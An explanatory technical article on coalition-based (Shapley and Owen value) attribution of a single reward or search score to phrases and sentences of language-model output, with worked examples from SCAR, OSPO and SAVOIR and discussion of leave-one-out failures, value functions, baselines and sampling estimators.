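# Coalition-based attribution of a reward to spans of language model output

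## One score for a whole text

Coalition-based attribution divides a single score among the parts of a text. A language model writes the text, a scoring system gives the whole of it one score, and an analyst wants to know how much of that score each phrase or sentence accounts for. To find out, the analyst deletes some parts, scores what remains, and compares the results. The rules for combining these comparisons come from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how people who earn something together might divide it.

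Most systems that grade text do so only once it is complete. A language model picks one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so a single grade may have to cover a hundred separate choices in one paragraph. Working out which choices were responsible for the grade is called credit assignment. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for models that learn from human preferences, and *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (OSPO; Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2026) addresses it mainly for models that write search queries.

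### Where the number comes from

One common source of the score is a reward model, a neural network that developers train on human comparisons. People pick the better of two answers to the same request, and training adjusts the network until the preferred answers tend to get higher scores. For an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, Cao and colleagues trained a reward model with a billion parameters on 92,000 such pairs. It agreed with the human choice on about 74% of the pairs in the validation set, so dividing up its score shows what influenced the model's score, which may not be what makes a summary good. Because training used only comparisons, only differences between scores are meaningful, and a reward of 4 can be called high or low only relative to other rewards.

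In the product-search experiments of Nath and colleagues, a language model rewrites a shopper's request into a fuller query, and a search engine ranks products against that query. The score is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on where the relevant products rank. In its standard form, each product contributes its relevance divided by log₂(rank + 1), so a relevant product counts for less the further down the list it appears. NDCG is the total of these contributions divided by the largest total any ordering could reach. If only one product is relevant, NDCG is 1/log₂(rank + 1), which gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.33 for seventh. This is the case for the fashion data in OSPO, where each query has one target product that competes with 99 others from similar categories.

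The remaining source of a score is a second language model that acts as judge, given written instructions. Cao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare pairs of summaries for coherence, relevance, conciseness and overall quality. Nath and colleagues had GPT-4o rate shopping queries from 1 to 5 for relevance, naturalness and grounding in a real need. A rating is already a score for one text, and pairwise verdicts can be converted into one by taking the text's share of wins. Both teams used judges only to check data or finished systems, and neither divided a judge's score among spans. Doing so is mathematically possible, but every partial text would need its own call to the judge, and Nath and colleagues warn that the cost would rise in proportion.

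### A query in three phrases

Suppose a shopper wants a blue dress for a wedding, and a language model writes the query "blue midi dress", "summer wedding", "elegant style". Nath and colleagues use this query as an example, with hypothetical scores, and give the whole query 0.82. The formula above could not produce that score with one target product, because it allows nothing between 0.63 and 1.

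A total score of 0.82 doesn't show how much each phrase contributed. "Blue midi dress" might have scored as well alone, each phrase might add little without another, or one phrase might lower the score while the other two make up for it. Scoring parts of the query is the way to distinguish these cases. "Blue midi dress" alone gets 0.6. Adding "summer wedding" raises the score to 0.85, and then adding "elegant style", which looks harmless or even helpful, lowers it by 0.03 to 0.82.

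A *span* is an unbroken piece of the generated text (a token, a phrase or a sentence) that receives credit. Cao and colleagues call it a text unit, Nath and colleagues a segment, and game theorists a player. A *coalition* is a set of spans that the analyst keeps while removing the others. There are 2ⁿ coalitions of n spans, counting the full text and the empty one, so three spans make eight. The *value function* v(S) is the score of the partial text that coalition S leaves. In the illustration, the empty coalition has v = 0 by convention.

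A *marginal contribution* is the change in score when a span joins a coalition. "Summer wedding" contributes 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25 when it joins "blue midi dress". It could also join "elegant style", both other phrases, or an empty coalition, and the change might differ in size or even sign each time. The illustration gives scores for only four of the eight coalitions, which is not enough to determine the overall contribution of "summer wedding". An attribution method must specify which marginal contributions to measure and how to average them.

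### Crediting the output, not the prompt

Another line of work uses the same game theory to credit the words of the prompt. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) deletes words from a user's request, has the model answer the shortened request, and measures how similar the new answer is to the original. Words whose removal changes the answer a lot get high credit. This credit measures a word's influence on the answer regardless of the answer's quality, so a misleading word that led the model to a terrible answer would also get high credit.

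To credit the output, the analyst deletes pieces of an existing answer and sends what is left to the scorer. The prompt stays the same and the model writes nothing new, so the analysis examines the scorer rather than the writer. Nath and colleagues specify in a footnote that their counterfactual concerns what a phrase adds to retrieval, not what the model would have written under other conditions. If the model had not written "summer wedding", it might have written "for a garden party", and deleting phrases from the existing answer cannot reveal that.

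People want span credit for two reasons. The first is to understand a score. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a model completes a film-review sentence that begins "While some scenes were". The completion calls the scenes "initially disturbing to sit through" and ends on a "deeply powerful and moving story". Their method gives "moving" +4.0 and "powerful" +2.2, and it gives negative credit to several tokens in the opening complaint. A reader can see at once which words raised the score, and can object if they were the wrong ones.

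The other reason is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces texts, and an algorithm then makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Usually the algorithm assigns the whole reward to the last token or gives every token equal credit, so in the dress query "elegant style" would be reinforced as much as "blue midi dress". SCAR and OSPO instead assign credit to individual spans. Errors in these credits matter more in training than in an explanation because the model learns from them.

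### Removing one span at a time

An obvious shortcut, called leave-one-out, is to remove each span on its own from the full text and record how far the score falls. The credit of span j is then v(all spans) minus v(all spans except j). A text of n spans needs only n + 1 scorings. In the dress query, "elegant style" gets a credit of 0.82 − 0.85 = −0.03, which seems reasonable.

Crediting each span with the drop in score when it is removed fails when two spans make the same contribution to the score. Suppose a query consists of "blue midi dress" and "mid-length dress in blue", and either phrase alone scores 0.6, as do both together. Removing either phrase leaves the score at 0.6 because the other is still there, so each phrase gets zero credit even though the query scores 0.6. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, describe this failure for parts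 of a neural network that play an identical and critical role in a prediction. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) has a two-feature example from finance in which both features also get zero.

Scoring each phrase alone does not fix this, because each would get 0.6, for a total of 1.2, twice the actual score. A better method is to add the phrases one at a time to an empty query and average what each one adds over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value. Here, whichever phrase comes first adds 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.3 over the two orders, and the credits sum to the actual score. Leave-one-out counts only the orders in which a span is added last, when another span may already have earned the same reward.

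Leave-one-out can distort credit substantially without erasing all of it. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a fully redundant case with three roles in a team of language-model agents. The reference attribution gave the roles 3, 11 and 0 points, while leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0, so the first role lost all its credit and the second lost about a quarter. This is a single case involving agents rather than phrases, but the same arithmetic applies to phrases.

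Two spans can be interchangeable as far as the score is concerned without being synonyms. NDCG reaches its maximum once the target product is in first place, so no further phrase can raise it. If "blue midi dress" and "summer wedding" were each enough to bring the right dress to the top, leave-one-out would give both of them zero, because removing either one would leave the score unchanged. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out a related weakness with pass-or-fail scores: when the payoff is simply whether the result is correct, leave-one-out can only classify a part as critical or irrelevant.

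Leave-one-out can also fail in the opposite way, by assigning more credit than the whole text earned. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a group that earns 1 if everyone takes part and 0 if anyone is missing, so removing any one member loses the full 1. The same would be true of a five-step proof if a judge model passed it only when no step was missing. Leave-one-out would give each step a credit of 1, for a total of 5, although the proof's score is 1.

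In both failures the spans depend on each other. Lundberg and Lee (2017) explain in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that Shapley-style methods compare predictions over all subsets of a model's input features because the effect of withholding one feature depends on the others. If every span adds a fixed amount whatever else is present, leave-one-out and the Shapley value agree exactly, so the shortcut is fine. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky offer a proof that the two can coincide only in a degenerate case, but the claim is too strong as worded. A construction elsewhere in their paper, in which each part contributes a constant flow, is a counterexample. How much leave-one-out misleads is therefore an empirical question that depends on how much the spans of a given text overlap or rely on one another. Model-written prose is repetitive often enough that it would be risky to assume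 the error is small.

The zeros are meaningful as a measure of redundancy. *MinShap* (2026) distinguishes whether a feature is redundant once all the others are available from how much it contributes to a prediction. An editor who wants to cut one phrase without lowering the score needs to know about redundancy, and zero is the right answer for either of the two blue-dress phrases, though it doesn't mean both can be cut. Someone who wants to divide up the 0.6, or train a model on the shares, needs to know about contribution.

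### From Shapley to OSPO

Lloyd Shapley published the averaging idea in 1953 in "A value for n-person games", which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics cites in its *Shapley value* entry. (OSPO's bibliography lists a different Shapley paper from that year, on stochastic games.) *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". According to *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008), it became a central concept of cooperative game theory, with uses in economics and politics. In 1977 Guillermo Owen adapted it to players who are sorted into groups beforehand. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee brought several earlier methods for explaining machine learning models under one Shapley-based scheme, SHAP, in which the features of an input are the players and share the model's prediction. In 2024 Horovicz and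 Goldshmidt made the words of a prompt the players in TokenSHAP. In May 2025 Cao and colleagues divided a reward model's score among spans of the output, using Owen's version to limit the number of scorings. In January 2026 Nath and colleagues divided search scores among spans in OSPO, with a simpler scheme that keeps only unbroken runs of spans. Some later papers use the names loosely. TokenSHAP subtracts the average result without a word from the average result with it, giving every sampled subset equal weight, which Shapley's formula does not do. OSPO uses the term "Owen value" for a plain average that involves no groups fixed in advance.

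## Choosing the spans and scoring partial texts

An analyst must decide where each span begins and ends, and what text to send to the scorer when some spans are missing, before computing any marginal contribution. These decisions define the game, so two analysts who use the same text, scorer and averaging rule can correctly compute different credits if they make these decisions differently.

### Tokens, phrases or sentences

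Cao and colleagues choose the size of the spans based on the length of the output. In very short outputs, such as film-review completions of 16 to 24 tokens, each token can be a span, while in long answers each sentence is a span. For lengths in between, they use a constituency parser, a program that breaks a sentence into phrases nested inside larger phrases. "A blue dress for a summer wedding" contains "for a summer wedding", which contains "a summer wedding". Nested phrases cannot all be spans, because the same word would then belong to several of them, so the analyst has to choose the level of nesting at which to divide the sentence.

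Larger spans greatly reduce the computation needed. A text of 24 tokens has 2²⁴ coalitions, almost 17 million, while the same text split into six phrases has 64. Practical methods score only a fraction of the coalitions, but they still need more computation when there are more spans. In Cao and colleagues' experiment on summarising Reddit posts, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as spans and 7 with constituents, and the reward rose about equally. The comparison uses one run of each version, because the token version took too much compute to repeat, so it can't rule out a modest advantage for either.

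Small spans also get credit that is hard to interpret. In the film-review example that ends with a "powerful and moving story", the word "and" gets +0.5 and the final full stop gets +0.8, slightly more than the +0.7 for "story". Neither "and" nor the full stop expresses an opinion about the film. Perhaps the text stops looking like normal English without them, and this affects the sentiment classifier's score.

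Large spans hide detail about how individual words affect the score. The same film-review completion is part of a single sentence, with the complaint in the completion's first half and the praise in its second. If each sentence were a span, one span would get the whole score, and the attribution would not separate the effect of "disturbing" from that of "moving".

Merging spans can change the total credit a stretch of text gets. Suppose a scorer gives 1 if "blue", "midi" and "dress" are all present and 0 otherwise. If each word is its own span, each completes the set in a third of the possible orders and gets 1/3, so "blue" and "midi" together get 2/3. If "blue midi" is one span, there are only two spans, each completes the set in half of the orders, and "blue midi" gets 1/2. So the credits of a phrase's tokens don't generally add up to the credit the phrase would get as a single span.

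Nath and colleagues use spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, to extract noun phrases, adjective-noun pairs and verb phrases from search queries. This gives about eight phrases per query in their fashion data. They split longer texts about a shopper's tastes into sentences with a pattern-matching rule.

The phrase extraction sometimes mistakenly produces fragments such as "a step" and "- wash", the latter presumably left over from a description of jeans. One coalition with such fragments reads "comfortable jeans a weekend outing - wash mid wash". Any credit that "- wash" receives is partly due to the extraction error, so the error affects which tokens the algorithm reinforces in training. Nath and colleagues blame these fragments for their weaker results with very wide coalitions. That is plausible, but confirming it would take a run with the phrases repaired.

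Phrase extraction can also lose words. Another of their coalitions includes the stretch "cooler spring days a rich blue hue shorter length neutral colors a coat", which has no verbs or prepositions to connect the phrases. If the extraction skips words, the coalition of all spans is a list of phrases rather than the text the model wrote. The credits then divide the score of the list, which may differ from the score of the text. Cutting a parse tree avoids this problem because every word belongs to some constituent.

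### Filling the gaps

The simplest way to build a partial text is to join the kept spans in their original order, as Nath and colleagues do. Cao and colleagues define the value function in the same way, as v(S) = r(x, y_S), where x is the prompt, y_S is the joined text and r is the reward model's score. However, their implementation replaces the removed tokens with blank spaces.

Joining the remaining spans can produce a sentence with a new meaning. For example, if the spans are "The film is not", "boring, it is" and "funny", removing the middle one leaves "The film is not funny". The middle span then gets credit for preventing a criticism that the original text never made. Leaving blanks marks where text is missing, but such runs of spaces will be rare in a reward model's training data. Nath and colleagues avoid joins of this kind by keeping only unbroken runs of spans, at least where the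 extraction has not dropped words in between.

Cao and colleagues call their blanks a practical approximation. They write that v(S) could ideally be the expected reward when the spans in S stay fixed and the language model samples the rest. To estimate this, an analyst would keep "blue midi dress", have the model write the rest of the query many times, and average the scores. Every scored text would then be complete.

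This definition measures something different from deletion, because the credits depend on what the model tends to write as well as on the scorer. If the model nearly always mentions a wedding when the shopper has asked for a wedding dress, then removing "summer wedding" changes little, because most samples will contain a similar phrase. The phrase would get almost no credit even if it is very useful to the search engine. Sampling also takes compute, and filling a gap in front of a fixed phrase is difficult. Language models usually write from left to right, so this requires a way to sample text that leads into the phrase.

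Sampling is most attractive where deletion fails completely. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit rule-based scorers that check only the final answer, as in mathematics. If such a scorer checks the last line of a solution, every coalition with the correct last line scores 1 and every other coalition scores 0, so the last line gets all the credit and the reasoning gets none. With sampling, the model finishes the solution afresh after each step, and the share of correct endings rises after a good step and falls after a bad one.

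Segment Policy Optimization, a 2025 training method, values steps in this way. Nath and colleagues cite it among the methods that use fresh continuations from the middle of a response. It keeps the text up to a cut point, samples several completions, and takes their average reward as the value of that opening. A segment's credit is the change in this value from just before the segment to just after it. The method needs only one value per cut point and only left-to-right sampling. But it considers the segments only in reading order, so it doesn't measure what a later segment would have been worth without an earlier one.

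*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines fresh continuations with coalitions. It trains language models to pursue private goals in role-played conversations, and each of the model's utterances is a player. To value a coalition, it rebuilds the conversation with only the kept utterances and the partner's replies to them. The two models then finish the conversation twice from that point, and v(S) is the average score of the two outcomes.

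In the worked example, Mia wants to finish a level of a video game while Benjamin wants help with a speech. The conversation scores 5.0 on average with none of Mia's four utterances kept and 8.0 with all of them, so 3.0 points of credit are shared among the four. Her refined offer, to finish within five minutes and then write a detailed outline, gets 1.5. Her closing remark gets 0.3, the smallest credit. The method then rescales the credits to run from 0 to 10, which turns the closing remark's 0.3 into 0 and hides its small positive contribution.

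Continuing the conversation gives the scorer a complete dialogue, but the dialogue may be incoherent because a partner's reply can refer to a removed utterance. The values are also noisy. Averaging two independent continuations per coalition halves the variance, so the difference between two such averages has the same variance as the score of a single conversation. Combining many coalitions, as Feng and colleagues do, reduces this noise but does not remove it.

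Their evidence that simulated futures help is weak. On 14 hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, the model trained with the full method scored 7.18 out of 10 for reaching its goals, against 6.96 for a variant with Shapley credits but no simulated futures. They say this variant used the original conversation's outcome as v(S). Taken literally, that would give every coalition the same value and every utterance a credit of zero. The variant must have worked in some other way, which makes the difference of 0.22 hard to interpret.

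### The score of an empty text

The total credit divided among the spans is v(all spans) minus v(no spans), so it depends on the score of the empty text. Nath and colleagues set this score to 0 for search queries, a natural choice with NDCG, where 0 means that the search found nothing relevant. For texts about a shopper's tastes, they use the reward model's score for the empty text, which can be negative.

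Cao and colleagues also set the empty text's score to 0 for reward models, which is harder to justify. Adding 10 to every score would leave a reward model's preferences unchanged. But with the empty text fixed at 0, the total credit to share would rise by 10, and each of n spans would get 10/n more under the Shapley value. Spans with slightly negative credit could become positive even though the text hadn't changed. If the reward model scores the empty text too, the added 10 cancels out.

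With sampled replacements, no convention is needed. For an empty coalition, the model writes a whole new response, so v(no spans) is the model's average score on that prompt. The spans' credits then sum to this response's score minus that average, which is zero if the response is of average quality.

### Scorers trained on complete texts

Joining spans and leaving blanks both rely on the scorer giving sensible scores to fragments, but there is little reason to expect this of a reward model. Reward models are usually trained with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Training fits these probabilities only to choices between complete answers, so it doesn't test the scores the model gives to partial ones.

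A partial text may score low because it lacks something valuable, which is what the analyst wants to know, or because it is badly formed. A span's marginal contribution reflects both effects, so a clause that adds little but makes a broken sentence grammatical can earn more credit than a useful clause that doesn't fix the grammar.

Nath and colleagues use this argument to explain why they did not compare their method with SCAR. They write that standard reward models cannot score partial completions but retrievers can. Their retrievers turn the query and each product description into a list of numbers, then rank products by how similar their lists are to the query's. Real shopping queries are short, averaging about 3.8 words in one of their datasets, so "blue midi dress" is an ordinary query. Their examples fit this account. The coalition about cooler spring days and a coat is barely grammatical,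 yet it scored a perfect 1.0. "Modern fit" and "sleek polished clean" scored 0, which seems right, since neither names a product.

Still, these are selected examples, and Nath and colleagues did not test how reliably either kind of scorer handles fragments. The average query length in a shopping dataset doesn't show what a retriever was trained on, and their retrievers are built on general-purpose sentence encoders. Their fashion model writes queries of two or three sentences, so fragments of its output are not always typical queries either. I also can't reconcile their objection to SCAR with their experiment on shoppers' tastes, where they send groups of sentences to a Bradley–Terry reward model.

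One possible remedy is a reward model that gives a separate reward to each segment, meaning a short, meaningful stretch of text. Researchers have built such models and trained them on people's choices between whole answers. This may help with openings, because the model learns to score a segment given the text before it. It doesn't obviously help with text that has a hole in the middle, which is no more common in the training data than before. People's choices also don't show which segment made an answer better, so the model has to infer this from many answers. The individual scores could be inaccurate even if a language model trained on them performs well. If they are accurate, an analyst could use them directly as credits and wouldn't need coalitions.

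### A twelve-sentence example

Nath and colleagues publish 32 scores for partial versions of one text, in which a model reasons about a shopper and ranks items the shopper might buy next. Their rule splits the text into twelve "sentences", S0 to S11. One is only an introductory line, "Here's my analysis:", and another is the final list of item numbers. The reward model scores the empty text at −3.229 and the full text at 2.698, a difference of 5.927 to divide among the sentences.

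The published scores cover every partial text that starts with S0 and every one that ends with S11, so the full text can be built one sentence at a time, either forwards from S0 or backwards from S11. The table shows how much each sentence changes the score when it is added.

| Sentence | Added from the beginning | Added from the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| S0: shopper likes comfortable, modestly priced basics | +6.911 | +0.894 |
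| S1: purchases cost about $0.01 each | +0.724 | −0.299 |
| S2: colours are mostly pastel and neutral | +0.345 | +0.220 |
| S3: shopper may want something for social events | −1.330 | −0.045 |
| S4: "Here's my analysis:" | +1.354 | −0.619 |
| S5: rules out swimwear and a sporty top | −7.765 | +0.037 |
| S6: rules out a blazer | +3.340 | −0.621 |
| S7: rules out an expensive dress | −1.406 | +0.937 |
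| S8: rules out expensive sweaters | +0.167 | −0.710 |
| S9: names four suitable items | +4.801 | +1.573 |
| S10: recommends something neutral and casual | −0.821 | +0.809 |
| S11: ranking of item numbers | −0.393 | +3.750 |
| Total | 5.927 | 5.927 |

Both columns have the same total, but S0 gets more than the whole amount in one and about 15% of it in the other. The credit changes sign for eight of the twelve sentences. Whichever sentence comes first gets a large positive credit, because the empty text scores so badly.

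S5 shows the largest disagreement. Adding it after S0–S4 lowers the score from 4.776 to −2.990, while adding it before S6–S11 raises the score from 2.510 to 2.546. Some dependence on context is expected, because coalition methods are meant to measure it. S5 rules out swimwear, which is useful if a recommendation follows, but S0–S5 stops before recommending anything. On this account, the fall is a real interaction between S5 and the missing sentences.

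The other scores make that account hard to accept in full. S0–S4 has the highest of the 32 scores, even though it also stops before recommending anything and ends on a colon with no analysis after it. Adding S5 to these five apparently excellent sentences lowers the score almost to that of an empty text. Adding S6, which rules out another item and still recommends nothing, then raises the score by 3.340 points.

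If the published numbers are the reward model's raw scores, as their range suggests, the Bradley–Terry formula converts these differences into odds of more than 2,300 to 1 that a person would prefer S0–S4 to the same text with S5 added. It also gives an 89% chance that a person would prefer S0–S4, which ends with a dangling colon, to the complete text. Neither figure is a believable prediction about people.

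The score seems to depend heavily on where the text ends. The ten texts that have at least three sentences and end with S11, including the full text, score between 1.804 and 3.131. The eleven that begin with S0 and stop before S11 score between −2.990 and 4.776. Reward models of this kind usually compute the score from the network's internal state at the last token, which could make them unduly sensitive to an unusual ending. The scores of the short fragments are consistent with this explanation. S4 and S5 together score 0.005, but S5 and S6 together score 2.415, so S5 seems to lower the score less when another sentence follows it.

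"Here's my analysis:" roughly shows how far the score can move without any change in information. It adds 1.354 in one direction and subtracts 0.619 in the other. Of the other 22 changes in the table, 15 are smaller than 1.354 in size. One nearly empty sentence is weak evidence for a margin of error, but it is enough reason not to read much into those 15 changes.

The same reward model will normally give the same fragment the same score every time, so scoring it again would not average the error away. The term "scorer noise" can therefore mislead if it suggests random variation. A better check would be to reword S5, swap in a different exclusion, or train a second reward model from a different random initialization. If the fall persisted in all three checks, that would be good evidence of interaction. With one score per fragment from one reward model, we can't tell exactly how much each cause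 contributes to the fall, though the pattern suggests that a large part comes from the scorer.

Nath and colleagues attach a short explanation to each score. They attribute the fall at S5 to "excessive pruning or bias" and say that S4 "helps logical segmentation". These explanations are conjectures made to fit the numbers. The log has no score for S6 and S7 together, but their table still lists it as a "likely small negative or neutral value". They also describe S0–S9, which scored 3.912, as having the highest reward observed before a penalty for length, although three shorter texts listed above it in the table scored higher.

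## The Shapley value of a span

Once an analyst has chosen the spans and a way to score partial texts, every coalition has a score, and the rest is arithmetic. For a text of n spans, the Shapley value of span j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out j, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of spans in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of j to S. The first bracket is a weight derived by imagining that the spans arrive one at a time in random order.

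The n spans can arrive in n! orders. Span j joins exactly the coalition S when the members of S arrive first, in any of |S|! orders, and the other n − |S| − 1 spans arrive after j, in any order. The weight is the share of all orders in which this happens.

Each coalition size gets the same total weight, 1/n, which the coalitions of that size split equally. With eight phrases, a phrase's score alone and its leave-one-out credit each have weight 1/8, while each of the 35 coalitions of three other phrases has weight 1/280. The weight on the empty coalition matters when a reward model gives an empty text a very low score. In the twelve-sentence example, adding S0 to the empty text raises the score by 6.911, which adds 0.58 to the Shapley value of S0 regardless of the other 2,047 comparisons.

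### The dress query in full

This example uses the four scores from Nath and colleagues (0 for the empty text, 0.60 for "blue midi dress", 0.85 for "blue midi dress" with "summer wedding", and 0.82 for the full query) and adds four invented ones to complete the game. The invented scores are 0.30 for "summer wedding", 0.10 for "elegant style", 0.35 for "summer wedding" with "elegant style", and 0.65 for "blue midi dress" with "elegant style". The table shows what each phrase adds in each of the six orders, with the phrases numbered as they appear in the query.

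| Order of arrival | 1: blue midi dress | 2: summer wedding | 3: elegant style |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Each row adds up to 0.82, so the averages do too.

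"Elegant style" gets a positive credit even though deleting it from the full query would raise the score. It lowers the score only when both other phrases are already there, which happens in two of the six orders. In the other four, it adds 0.05 or 0.10. The sign of the credit depends on the scores invented for this example. If "elegant style" scored 0 alone and added nothing when only one other phrase was present, its credit would be −0.01.

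### Four axioms and one rule

The case for this particular average rests on a uniqueness result. Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms, in every game:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to v(all spans) minus v(no spans).
- Symmetry: two spans that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them get the same credit.
- Null player: a span that never changes the score of any coalition gets zero.
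- Linearity: if one score is a weighted sum of two others, its credits are the same weighted sum of their credits.

Linearity is useful when a reward has several parts. In their experiment on shoppers' tastes, Nath and colleagues give a reward model's score a weight of 90% and a check of the output format a weight of 10%. If both parts scored every partial text, an analyst could compute Shapley credits for each part and combine them in the same proportions. This would not work for a nonlinear transformation of the score, such as converting rewards into probabilities of winning a comparison.

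The dress query shows why the axioms allow only one answer. Its three phrases score 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 on their own. "Blue midi dress" and "summer wedding" score 0.85 together, but their solo scores sum to 0.90, so the pair has a joint effect of −0.05. The other two pairs have the same joint effect. The solo scores and pair effects sum to 0.85, but the full query scores 0.82, which leaves a joint effect of −0.03 for all three phrases.

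Each of these effects is a small game in which the score changes only if certain phrases are all present. Phrases outside that set are null players and get nothing. Those inside it are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency require them to split the effect equally. By linearity, a phrase's Shapley value is the sum of its shares in these games. "Elegant style" gets 0.10 − 0.025 − 0.025 − 0.01 = 0.04, the same as before. Any set of coalition scores can be decomposed into such games.

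Dropping an axiom lets in other rules, and they can give very different credits for the same query.

| Rule | Credits for phrases 1, 2 and 3 | Total | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Shapley value | 0.54, 0.24, 0.04 | 0.82 | none |
| Equal split | 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.82 | null player |
| Marginal contributions in reading order | 0.60, 0.25, −0.03 | 0.82 | symmetry |
| Leave-one-out | 0.47, 0.17, −0.03 | 0.61 | efficiency |

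Nath and colleagues list efficiency, symmetry and linearity as the fairness properties of the Shapley value but omit the null player axiom. An equal split satisfies the three listed properties and is ruled out only by the null player axiom. That split is the uniform credit that OSPO is supposed to improve on.

Linearity is harder to defend as fair. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and the null player. The paper describes a rule that satisfies every axiom except linearity by giving null players zero and splitting the total equally among everyone else. No phrase in the dress query is a null player, so "elegant style" would get 0.27 under this rule, as much as "blue midi dress". Few people would call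 that fair, which is an argument for linearity, but the example also shows how much of the final answer depends on the axiom with the weakest intuitive support.

### Estimating the credits from fewer scores

The exact calculation needs all 2ⁿ coalition scores, because the formula for each span uses every coalition, whether or not it contains that span. Eight phrases require 256 scores, and twelve sentences require 4,096. The 32 published scores for the twelve-sentence text cover less than 1% of its coalitions, which is too few to calculate its exact Shapley values.

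Permutation sampling uses a random selection of orders instead of all of them. The analyst draws an order, adds the spans one by one, records each change in score, and repeats. Averaging a span's changes over the sampled orders gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value, and the credits add up to the right total even after a single order. Each order requires at most n − 1 new scores, since every order shares the empty and full texts.

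The error depends on how much a span's marginal contribution varies with context. With m independent orders, the standard error is the standard deviation of these contributions divided by √m. In the dress query the standard deviation is about 0.054 for each phrase, so ten orders give a standard error of 0.017. This is small relative to the credit of "blue midi dress", but over 40% of the credit of "elegant style". Small credits are the most likely to come out with the wrong sign, and a single order would give "elegant style" a negative credit one time in three.

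Sampling each order together with its reverse can make the estimates much more accurate. In the dress query, averaging any order with its reverse gives all three credits to within 0.01, because a phrase that comes early in one comes late in the other. If spans interact only in pairs, the errors cancel completely.

The two columns of credits for the twelve-sentence text come from an order and its reverse, so averaging each sentence's two credits gives a rough estimate of its Shapley value. S0 gets +3.90, S11 gets +1.68 and S5 gets −3.86. The two credits for S5 are far apart, and we can't tell from one pair of orders how close their average is to the true value. Each further pair would need up to 22 more scores.

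KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced and Feng and colleagues use for conversations, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for one number per span such that, for each coalition, the numbers of the kept spans add up as closely as possible to v(S) − v(no spans). The squared error for a coalition of s spans has the weight

w(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so the usual solution is to make the fit match those two scores exactly. If the regression includes every coalition, the best-fitting numbers are the Shapley values.

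In the dress query, the six remaining coalitions all have weight 1/3. The credits 0.54, 0.24 and 0.04 predict scores that are 0.06 too low for every single phrase and 0.07 too low for every pair. No other three numbers that add up to 0.82 give a smaller total squared error. Even a good estimate of the Shapley values can therefore predict the scores of partial texts badly if the spans interact.

With eight spans, a coalition of one or seven spans has 20 times the weight of a coalition of four. Feng and colleagues therefore sample very small and very large coalitions first, up to a limit of 200 coalitions. This avoids scoring coalitions that would have little influence, but it leaves little data on effects that appear mainly in mid-sized coalitions. Sampling more coalitions reduces the resulting error and the noise from the simulated conversations, but it doesn't correct errors that a scorer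 makes consistently on fragments.

### Representing what is missing

Most criticism of Shapley explanations concerns models that predict from tabular data, where each feature is a column such as age or income. These models usually need a value in every column, so the value function is an average prediction with the features in S fixed and the others filled in. Kumar and colleagues argue that both common ways of filling in the missing values cause problems.

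One way to fill in the unknown features is to draw values that are typical given the known ones, such as incomes typical for someone of that age. A feature that the model never uses can then receive credit because it helps to predict one that the model does use. The alternative, drawing values without regard to the known features, prevents this indirect credit but produces unrealistic inputs. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, one feature is always the product of two others, and independent draws almost always break this relation. The explanation then depends on predictions for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Kumar and colleagues also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on realistic data but behaved differently on KernelSHAP's artificial inputs, so the explanations made the models look fair.

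According to Kumar and colleagues, KernelSHAP is defined on tabular data as filling in missing features with values that depend on the known ones, but its algorithm draws values that ignore them. Drawing more samples will not close this gap. This may help explain a result in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), which compared the output of the SHAP software with exact Shapley values. The two sets of values essentially never matched, and their rankings of the features almost never did. The gap does not arise when the value function is defined as the score of a text with spans deleted, because the scorer returns that value directly.

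Both ways of filling in the columns have defenders. Adler and colleagues, whom Kumar and colleagues cite, see indirect credit as useful because it can expose a model that relies on a stand-in for a protected characteristic. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the output. Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions, so a feature's Shapley value depends on which question one asks.

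The same choice exists for text. Deleting spans creates unusual inputs, and the reward model that preferred a text ending on a dangling colon behaved by accident like the models Slack and colleagues designed to act differently on such inputs. Filling the gaps with sampled text instead gives spans indirect credit. Suppose a search engine ignores the word "formal", but the language model tends to write "evening gown" after it. With sampled text, "formal" would get credit for the effect of "evening gown".

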